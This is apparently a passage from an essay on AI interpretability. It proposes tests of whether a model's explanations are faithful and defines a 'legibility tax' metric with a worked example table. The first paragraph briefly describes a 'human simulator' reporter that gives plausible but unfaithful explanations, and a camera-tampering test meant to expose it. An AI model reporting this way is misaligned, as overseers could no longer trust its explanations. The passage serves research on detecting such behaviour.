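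Researchers can test whether an explanation shows how a system behaves by asking readers to use it to predict the system's output in new cases. This has already been done with language models as the readers, and it could be done with people. The cases should include some in which a plausible but unfaithful explanation would lead to the wrong prediction. In the vault, for example, researchers could tamper with the camera and see whether the reporter mentions it. This would reveal a human simulator, but only for tricks that the researchers can think of and carry out.

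If the aim is to learn from a system, tests should require people to use its ideas without its help, as the grandmasters did in the chess study. After reading an account of the lattice attack, cryptographers could try to work out how much slower it becomes if the rank doubles, or explain why the same approach fails on unstructured lattices. Mathematicians who had read a summary of the Riemann proof could try to prove a related result with the same method. A control group should study something else for the same time. Such tests take a lot of expert time, but someone who merely feels they understand would have trouble passing.

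The legibility tax itself means little unless developers report how much legibility they got for it. They could set a required level of discrimination, *d*, along with a time limit for readers, and calculate

tax at *d* = accuracy of the best system − accuracy of the best system whose readers reach *d*

Suppose a developer has three versions of a model:

| Version | Accuracy | Clarity rating (out of 7) | Discrimination |
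|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for correct answers | 90% | 4.0 | 10 points |
| The same answers, rewritten fluently | 90% | 6.0 | 10 points |
| Trained to be checkable | 84% | 5.5 | 40 points |

If readers need a discrimination of 40 points, the legibility tax is 6 points of accuracy, although it would appear to be zero if we judged the fluent version by its clarity ratings. If the next generation of all three versions is 5 points more accurate with the same discrimination, the tax at 40 points is still 6, however much the clarity ratings have risen. The tax would become small if the checkable version instead caught up with the others in accuracy.

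This measure needs adjusting for very accurate models because when people accept nearly every answer, discrimination is bound to be small, even if they are good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can avoid this by having readers rate how likely each answer is to be right instead of accepting or rejecting it. They can then set the cut-off so that 95% of right answers pass, and report what share of wrong ones fail. Two models' results would then be comparable even if one makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 answers and the other makes 20.
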